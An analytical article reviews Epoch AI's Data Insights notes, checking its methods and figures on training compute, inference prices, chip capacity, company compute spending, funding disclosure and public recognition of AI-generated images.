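# Epoch AI's Data Insights: short quantitative notes on trends in AI

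## What the series is and how a note is made

*Data Insights* is a series of short notes on trends in artificial intelligence from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its researchers have published the notes under their own names since 2024. Each note has one quantitative claim, a graph showing it, and an explanation of the data and method behind it. The headline is usually the claim itself, as in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, from October 2026.

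According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled figures on machine learning models. Their best-known subject was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that they are only practical to write using powers of ten. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A 2022 paper on the growth of training compute was successful enough that the volunteers turned their project into an organisation.

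In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) explains the short format by saying that its audience is busy, and calls the notes "accessible and citable sources for important AI trends". Jaime Sevilla, the director, gives a broader reason in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He argues that, by default, most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and late view of it. Epoch also makes the notes easy to cite. For example, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) has a finished reference beneath its text, plus a BibTeX entry for academic bibliographies.

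### From model counts to polls

The series grew out of a database launch. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the "Data on AI" page went online on 19 June 2024 with two datasets, one of about 800 historically significant models and one of about 180 models above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI promised "key insights" alongside them. At least one note, *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024), has the same date. It gives a count of 84 open-weight models above 10²³ FLOP, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, with three sentences of commentary.

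Epoch AI's database page, *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), included three companion notes. They covered the increasing pace of large-model releases, the dominance of language models (198 of 221) and the countries where developers work. Over half of the models were from the United States. Much of this material came from a longer report, in which Epoch AI had counted 81 models above 10²³ FLOP by 2024. The database page listed 127 by October of that year. The count for 2020 fell from 11 in the report to five on the page, so Epoch must have revised either the data or its counting method.

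Output then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* gives a total of 14 notes for the year and a plan to publish weekly in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), published on 23 December, gives 36 notes for that year. The impact report of January 2026 gives 38, which is 2.7 times the 2024 total and about three notes every four weeks, slightly short of the plan. Epoch's output of long reports and papers fell by 30% over the same year, to 14. The totals for notes are not exact. The index of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed 67 notes in March 2026, about six more than the sum of the yearly totals and the nine notes from early 2026.

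The subjects have drifted a long way from where they started. Popular notes of 2025 dealt with the falling price of using models and with what OpenAI did with its computing power. Early 2026 brought a run of notes on company finances, among them the capital spending of the large cloud companies and Anthropic's revenue against OpenAI's. Of the ten most recent notes on 3 December 2026, three concern chips and computing capacity and one compares open-weight with closed models on cybersecurity. The other six rest on quite different material:

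- what Anthropic spends on compute, and what OpenAI's researchers use in coding agents;
- whether US adults have suffered cyber incidents, and whether they can recognise AI-generated images;
- how often authors of biology and mathematics preprints acknowledge using AI.

None of the ten is about training compute or training costs, although Epoch AI still lists both as typical topics at the top of the index.

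### The parts of a note

The note on training compute since 2010 shows the standard layout. Epoch AI puts growth at 4.4 times per year in the two opening sentences and attributes most of it to higher spending. A table lists the models behind the graph, from a small vision network at the University of Montreal in 2010 to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September 2025, with the domain, developer, date and FLOP for each. Below the table, a Creative Commons licence allows anyone to use, distribute and reproduce the work if they credit the source and authors.

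Epoch describes the method under the heading "Learn more about this graph". The data came from its database, which then held over 2,700 models. Epoch kept only notable models (those that meet at least one of its criteria for importance) from after 2010 and dropped any without a date or a training-compute figure, which left 428. The "Analysis" section describes a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time. The slope of the line gives a constant growth factor per year. Epoch reports this with a 90% confidence interval, meaning that intervals built the same way would contain the true value in 90% of repeated samples if the model's assumptions hold.

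Under "Assumptions and limitations", Epoch warns that other subsets of models give somewhat different trends, and it assumes that its compute estimates are unbiased. The results table gives 4.7 times per year, while the summary gives 4.4. Both lie inside the interval of 4.3 to 5.2, so the difference matters little, but two people can cite the same note correctly and quote different numbers.

Some notes spend much more space on the method than on the finding. For a count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI describes how it searched company releases, leaderboards and download rankings, gives a reason for including each model, tests its own estimating method and offers the data for download. For a few models, including GPT-4, it links to a notebook that shows the calculations. This is much more detail than the three sentences of June 2024, and it lets a reader dispute a single entry instead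 of the whole graph.

A number attributed to Epoch AI may come from one of its databases rather than from a note. Epoch updates the databases continually, whereas each note is dated and presents an argument. Epoch lists more than a dozen datasets and data collections behind the notes, most with download links. They cover models, benchmark scores, chip sales, company finances, polls, and data centres that Epoch tracks through satellite images and building permits. The common unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

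Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard collects current headline rates and lets the reader switch between ways of expressing them. For example, new computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 per year, which is the same as doubling every nine months. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor per year), which gives 9.1 for a factor of 2.5.

Long reports cover questions too big for one graph, such as whether the scaling of AI can continue to 2030. Posts in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. Epoch attaches no such reservation to the notes, so it is fair to hold the institute responsible for them.

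### Where a training-compute figure comes from

Companies rarely publish a model's training compute, so most notes on the subject depend on estimates. The database described in Epoch AI's *Records* holds 3,731 models, but only 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. Epoch classes 1,128 models as notable because of a record result, many citations, wide use, a high training cost or historical significance. It marks 138 as frontier models, meaning they ranked among the top five by training compute when they came out. Elsewhere, Epoch also uses "frontier" for the most capable models.

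Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. The one Epoch prefers is to count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the result is multiplied by the number of passes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for any given token, only the active parameters count.

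Training compute is easy to estimate for Llama 3.1-405B, the open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch's table.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

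Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs. OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch assumed a number format that gives the V100 a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 30%, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both assumptions are reasonable guesses, but they are still guesses, which is why Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

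For Llama 2-70B, an unusually well-documented model, Epoch AI could estimate training compute both ways. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Estimating from hardware use, with 1.72 million chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 40%, gives 7.7 × 10²³. The figure in the table, 8.1 × 10²³, falls between them. The two estimates differ by about 9%, which is negligible on a graph that spans ten or more powers of ten.

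When a developer discloses neither set of inputs, as is often the case with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

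Epoch AI tested its compute estimates by holding out models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. An error of that size would not change a fifteen-year trend much, but it can easily put a single model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch found 33 models that it thinks exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out.

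Some estimates rest on even less evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch relied on comments from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by a cloud provider's prices. Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the note on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but more than three times as high, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in the note on compute since 2010.

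Epoch AI grades its entries by confidence. The 90% interval is a factor of three either way for a "Confident" figure, a factor of ten for a "Likely" one, and a factor of about 31 for a "Speculative" one. Epoch's example of a speculative figure is its estimate for GPT-4, which used inputs from secondhand reports.

Benchmark scores are not good evidence of how much compute was used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because these models do extra computation at inference, when answering requests. Epoch judges that both probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but gives no specific estimate. The regression excludes models without one, so the graph of training compute leaves out some of the most important models of 2024 and 2025.

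### Who pays

Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million, with 21 full-time staff. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The Coefficient Giving grants listed on Epoch AI's *Funders* page total about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with a stated amount total little more than $2 million.

The rest is paid work, some of it for the companies whose products Epoch measures. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned evaluations of their models, and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Investment firms and government bodies are clients too.

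Epoch AI reports that Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of data on AI, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, commissioned notes in 2025. ARIA's was about generations of AI chips. Google DeepMind has a less obvious link to the notes. Several of them use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and the index's method comes from a paper that Google DeepMind commissioned and co-wrote. Epoch launched the index independently, but the index ranks Google's models along with those of other developers.

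This makes Epoch AI's disclosure rules important, although none of it shows that a client has ever influenced a note. Epoch AI commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and any data-access agreement with industry. Before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. It names donors who give $70,000 or more and may leave out paid engagements under $30,000. It gives amounts for nearly all the donors it lists but not for the clients. It also says it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it stands to gain if the industry it measures does well.

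While building FrontierMath, Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, and OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. In his June 2025 account, Sevilla called the partial disclosure a mistake and conceded that the exclusive access had lowered confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. He promised that in future Epoch would tell all contributors about funding without being asked, and would name who funded each benchmark it released.

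## Growth rates fitted to databases

Most of Epoch's best-known figures are growth rates, and nearly all of them are slopes from log-linear regressions. In symbols, the fitted line is:

log₁₀(quantity) = a + b × time in years

growth factor per year = 10ᵇ

Real data scatter around the line, so the regression finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A slope b of 0.7, for example, means that the quantity grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, per year. The 90% interval comes from the standard error of the slope, which measures how much b would vary from sample to sample.

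The calculation always produces a growth rate, even if growth was not steady. Analysts also have to decide beforehand which models to count, when to start the series and how to handle missing values. These decisions can move the result well outside the interval.

### Training compute

The headline of Epoch's note on models since 2010, which appears in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, gives compute as doubling "roughly every six months". Doubling exactly every six months would be growth of 4× a year. The note's summary gives 4.4× a year, which is a doubling every 5.6 months, and its results table gives 4.7×, which is a doubling every 5.4 months.

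The narrow interval around the 4.7× describes only the slope. The line describes the whole group fairly well but is a very poor guide to any single model. The R² of 0.60 means that the line accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and the remaining 40% is large in absolute terms. In the table behind the graph, Epoch AI lists FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model from June 2025, at 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5.0 × 10²⁶. The two models were released within a month of each other, but their compute differs by a factor of more than 50,000.

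The interval is probably also too narrow. The standard formula treats the 428 models as independent, but some are near-copies of others. Google's PaLM, U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva all took between 2.5 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train because the last three are further-trained versions of the first.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on models in the top five by compute and has a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Because growth compounds, the difference between 4.4× and 5× a year becomes almost twofold after five years, with total growth of about 1,650 times at the lower rate and 3,125 times at the higher one.

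In a report from 2024, Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary and showed how much the answer depends on the sample:

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Notable models | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5 to 11.8 | 5.6 months |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
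| Top ten, without two AlphaGo models | after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Top ten, with the AlphaGo models | after 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8 to 4.1 | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

Epoch attributes most of the 9.5× growth rate for language models to catching up. Language models started small, grew quickly once they became popular, and slowed when they reached the largest scale in the field, around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. Extending the 9.5× rate into the future would have treated a one-off jump as a lasting trend.

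Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the recent growth rate for top-ten models from 4.2× to 3.3×. Epoch left them out of its preferred estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games. Epoch's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the compute for Google's translation system from the year before. A model that small could not have distorted the trend among top-ten models, so Epoch must have sharply cut its estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute after fitting the trend.

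Epoch also compared steady exponential growth, which is a straight line on a log scale, with a line that bends, a line that jumps and a curve that keeps accelerating, using a score that penalises extra parameters. For notable models, no alternative was reliably better, though Epoch could not rule out an acceleration. For top-ten models, the line that bends was clearly better, and it showed slower growth after about 2018.

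The best argument for growth of 4× to 5× a year is that it fits Epoch's estimates for later models. Epoch extrapolated from GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 to GPT-4's release in March 2023. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4× and 3 × 10²⁵ at 5×, on either side of its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. For Grok 4, which came out after the report, the same method gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025 at the slower rate and 1.2 × 10²⁷ at the faster one. Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ falls between them, nearer the slower rate.

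Models without a compute estimate are left out, and they probably differ from the models in the table, so omitting them may distort the fitted growth rates. Seven models in the table are newer than Grok 4, and six of them are open-weight models, whose developers publish the figures that an estimate needs. The largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is not in the table.

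In September 2026 Epoch still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had grown 5× a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either no developer trained a model that large, or at least one did and outsiders lack the information to estimate its compute. A regression on known models cannot show which is true. If the largest recent runs are missing from the data, the fitted line is too low at its recent end and Epoch is understating growth.

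The 428 models include none from 2026, since the table ends in September 2025. It is harder to check whether the dashboard, which Epoch updated in November 2026, includes any. Epoch describes the growth since 2020 as a factor of about 10,000. At 5× a year, that takes 5.7 years, or from the start of 2020 to autumn 2025. This is weak evidence because 10,000 is a round number, but it suggests that the frontier trend also contains few or no 2026 models. It is safer to read "5× per year since 2020" as a description of the period up to 2025.

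### Inference prices

Missing data matter less for prices, because companies have to publish what they charge. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of performance fell. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, such as the score of GPT-4.
2. Go through the models that reach this score in order of release, and keep each one that is cheaper than all the earlier ones.
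3. Fit a log-linear regression to the prices of the models kept, provided that there are at least four.

The price is in dollars per million tokens, with input tokens counting three times as much as output tokens. Epoch applied the method to six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and human preferences between chatbots. One of them is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. These are the models that Epoch kept for GPT-4's level on it:

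| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

From GPT-4 to Phi 4, the price fell by a factor of 312 in 21 months, or about 27× a year. Epoch's headline figure for this case is 40× because it comes from a fitted line, which starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

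The decline behind both numbers was uneven. The price fell 46-fold between late February and early May 2024, then barely moved over the next seven months. A line through the first five models alone would have a slope of about 75× a year. The method also records a model only when the price drops, so a long spell without a cheaper model at the end of a series does not show up in the data until the next drop.

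Across all benchmarks and performance levels, Epoch found that prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. In its table, the 9× rate is for coding at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the price fell from $3.25 to $0.12 over eighteen months, based on six models. The 900× rate is for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four models, the minimum that Epoch allows. The price at that level fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900× rate is that pace extrapolated to a full year.

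Epoch warns that the fastest declines are recent and may not persist. When it removed the data from before 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200×. Epoch interprets this as an acceleration, which is plausible, but shorter series also give more extreme slopes. The increase may also reflect developers training models with particular benchmarks in mind, which Epoch thinks became more common after 2024. Such training can let a cheap model match GPT-4's score without being as useful.

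Epoch left out reasoning models. These produce many more tokens per answer than other models, so a low price per token can still mean a high price per task. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but it also omits the kind of model that was then becoming dominant among the most capable models.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025) uses the price of a whole benchmark run, so a model that needs more tokens costs more. It reports that the price of a given level of performance fell by 5× to 10× a year, far below Epoch's median and around the bottom of its range.

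The number of tokens is the obvious explanation, and Epoch had already examined it. For six of its trends, the price per token and the full cost of running the evaluation fell at similar rates. The largest gap was 200× a year for the full cost against 400× for the price per token, and a factor of two is not enough to turn 50× into 5× or 10×. The check did not cover reasoning models, where token counts differ most. The choice of performance levels also matters, since Epoch's highest rates come from short series that began at the launch price of a new frontier model.

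On a third measure, the rate of decline depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* cites work by Erol and colleagues on the "cost-of-pass", roughly the expected cost of getting one correct answer. This cost fell by 24.5× a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but by only 3.23× a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition. On MATH-500, the fitted prices in Epoch's table imply declines ranging from about 18× a year at GPT-3.5 Turbo's level of performance to several hundred times a year at GPT-4o's.

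For someone budgeting for a task, the estimate of 5× to 10× a year is the better starting point because it includes everything the user pays for. Epoch's range better describes the change in list prices between 2021 and early 2025. Both show prices falling, and even a 5× annual drop would be extraordinary for most goods. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch concluded in its 2026 report on "the plunging price of thought" that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history.

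### Computing capacity

Two notes on the world's supply of AI chips seem to disagree. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, published in January 2026, estimates growth at 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October, Epoch's estimate of the doubling time was nine months, or 2.5× a year.

Most of the difference between the January and October growth rates comes from the starting date, rather than from a sharp slowdown in 2026. The October trend begins in 2024, so it leaves out 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, additions of capacity grew roughly 6× because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. The January rate combined that exceptional year with more ordinary ones. One year at 6× and two years at 2.5× multiply to 37.5, which is an average of 3.3× a year.

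Over a five-year forecast, growth of 3.3× a year would multiply quarterly sales by about 390, and growth of 2.5× a year by about 98. The lower rate is the more sensible default unless there is reason to expect another surge like the one in 2023.

In both notes, Epoch fitted the lines to the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The October headline includes the word "new", but the January headline and summary refer to total capacity. The total would grow at the same rate as sales if sales had always grown at one constant rate, but it does not after a surge. In Epoch's table, Nvidia and Google chips sold in the last quarter of 2024 had 2.9 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier. The cumulative total for the two companies grew 3.6 times over the same year, from about 1.6 million to 5.6 million H100-equivalents. The total can therefore double faster than every nine months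 for a while, even if sales double every nine months.

The number of chips sold differs from the number in use because chips are installed some time after they are sold, and some old chips have stopped working. Epoch does not subtract these failed chips, which it considers negligible at these growth rates.

The January series also has a break. Nvidia's figures start in early 2022 and Google's in late 2022, but those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. Epoch expects this to have little effect because these three companies made up less than 10% of the total at that point. That is true of all chips sold up to then, but the regression uses quarterly figures, and in the first quarter of 2024 the three companies account for about 25% of the computing power in Epoch's table. Refitting the line to Nvidia and Google alone lowers the growth factor by about a tenth, which would lengthen the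 doubling time from seven months to about seven and a half. Epoch's conclusion still holds, and the October trend avoids the problem by starting in 2024.

The newest data are the hardest to interpret. Epoch sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. A single supplier can also affect the overall growth rate. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, credit this with helping to sustain the 2.5× growth. Epoch AI adds that the number of chips rose by only about 65%. The rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful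 TPUs.

The measured growth rate also depends on the unit. H100-equivalents leave out memory and other features that affect how well a chip runs AI agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that Epoch's direct measure of capacity for this work grew 4.6× in one year, against 2.6× for raw computing power. Epoch also found that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but this trend concerns individual sites and is separate from the seven-month figure above.

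Training compute and chip capacity cannot both keep growing at these rates indefinitely. If frontier training compute grows 5× a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5×, the share of new capacity used by the largest training runs doubles each year, and developers would eventually run out of chips.

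## Estimates from financial reports, polls and counts of papers

The growth rates for training compute cover only the final run that produces each model. Companies also use chips for research, trial runs and serving customers, and they rarely publish the split. In a 2025 note, Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI and concluded that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch added up a few press figures and its own cost estimates rather than fitting a trend, so the conclusion depends on the accuracy of each number.

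### OpenAI's compute in 2024

The press figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The Information and The New York Times reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the last amount amortised (spread across the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch therefore treated the $1 billion as one year's share of a larger bill, assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. That gives $6.8 billion in total, of which $5 billion is for research and development (R&D). Epoch merged training with research because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

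The doubling is debatable because, on a two-year schedule, the 2024 accounts would include half of that year's research bill and half of the previous year's. Doubling gives the right answer only if the 2023 bill was close to zero. If OpenAI spent the same amount in both years, the 2024 bill was $1 billion. With a schedule longer than two years, the 2024 bill could be above $2 billion.

Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch had better evidence about the chips and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it worked out the cost directly:

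cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The estimate of the number of chips is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its two ends, and it suits ranges whose ends differ by a large factor. Multiplying the three midpoints gives a cost of about $390 million, for about 185 million chip-hours. The cost would be about $1.2 billion if every input were at the top of its range, but that would require three unlikely values at once. If the inputs vary independently and log-normally, the 90th percentile of the cost is only about $750 million.

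The chip-hours also help in choosing between Epoch's two conflicting figures for GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 185 million H100-hours yield about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the higher figure. The lower figure would imply utilisation of about 10%, which is very low for a large training run.

The other models add little by comparison. Epoch's range for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run at the midpoint would cost roughly $40 million at the same utilisation. Epoch estimates that all the final runs together cost about $480 million. That leaves $4.5 billion of R&D compute for everything else, which Epoch calls experiments. The table below shows how that remainder changes under less favourable assumptions.

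| Assumption | Final runs | Experiments | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | 66% | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 at the top of every range | $1.3bn | $3.7bn | 55% | 74% |
| Research compute of $1bn | $0.5bn | $3.5bn | 61% | 88% |
| Both | $1.3bn | $2.7bn | 47% | 68% |

If only one of these changes is made, experiments still account for most of OpenAI's compute. Making both brings their share to just under half, though they still account for about two-thirds of R&D compute. The claim that experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute is therefore much safer to cite than the claim that they took most of its total compute.

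Two other weaknesses matter less. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, so part of the spending figure is a forecast. Epoch checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses, and found it plausible. The $1.8 billion for inference presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch thinks this was probably less than OpenAI spent on inference. Even if the two were equal, experiments would be about 53% of the combined total.

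A better objection is that the word "experiments" is too narrow. Epoch calculated the amount by subtraction, so it includes everything except the final runs of released models: basic research, small trial runs, synthetic data, failed runs and complete models that OpenAI never released. A very large training run with disappointing results would count as an experiment here, although most people would call it training. The note is good evidence that final runs were a small part of R&D spending, but it doesn't break down the rest.

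### The same ratio at MiniMax and Z.ai

A result from one company in one year might be an exception. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending, which let Epoch repeat the calculation with company accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the final training runs from each model's training compute, chip prices and utilisation.

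| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The share is small in all three cases, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models, Hailuo. Epoch's 90% interval for the cost of training Hailuo 02 runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's share of the experiments.

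Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not research on its own hardware. Denain and Wu also give the utilisation for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, as 5–20% in the article but 1–10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs. This is unlikely to lift their share from a fifth to a majority, but it could change the ranking of the companies.

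Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders. If so, final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion, because the data cover only three companies and the error bars are wide.

These ratios all measure spending. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

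### Anthropic's compute spending

Epoch AI's evidence on Anthropic improved a great deal within a year. An earlier comparison of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai relied on The Information's account of Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) appeared in November 2026, after Anthropic had applied to list its shares and published its accounts.

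You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The recent figure almost certainly comes from Anthropic's listing documents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the October filing used the same category for the first half of the year. Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November, sixteen days before You's note. The 2023 figure probably comes from the same documents, since a US prospectus normally covers several past years. These documents are much more reliable than leaked projections, although the 2026 accounts are unaudited.

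The growth rate is easy to check. The midpoint of 2023 and the midpoint of the third quarter of 2026 are about 3.1 years apart, and $40 billion is 92 times $433 million:

growth factor per year = 92^(1/3.125) ≈ 4.3

An unusual quarter could distort a rate based on two points, and spending in this quarter was more than twice the quarterly average for the first half. Replacing it with the first half of 2026 gives 3.9× a year, and using all nine months gives 4.1×, both of which round to the headline figure of 4×.

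Spending and computing power can grow at different rates, though. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. So part of that quarter's jump in spending was a higher price for the same capacity. The effect on the three-year rate is modest. If short-term compute cost 50% more, for example, removing the premium would lower the rate from 4.3× to 4.0×. Newer chips also delivered more computing power per dollar over those three years, which would make computing power grow faster relative to spending.

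Josh You compares Anthropic's compute spending, which grew 4× a year, with OpenAI's, which grew 3×. The OpenAI rate also looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and reports that it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI spends that much, its spending will have grown 2.7× a year. Anthropic's faster growth partly reflects its much smaller starting point, so extending both rates far into the future would be a mistake.

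### Recognising AI-generated images

Epoch has also begun to collect evidence from the public. Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das reported in a December 2026 note that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, which Epoch describes as close to chance.

If people recognise some images for certain and toss a coin for the rest, a drop in score from 71% to 54% means that the share of images they recognise fell from 42% to 8%.

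Whether 54% differs from 50% depends on the number of answers. With 2,000 independent answers, the 90% interval would be about 1.8 points either way, narrow enough to rule out pure guessing. But the images are also a sample, so if thousands of people judged the same few pictures, the score for the model that made them would be much less certain than the score for those pictures.

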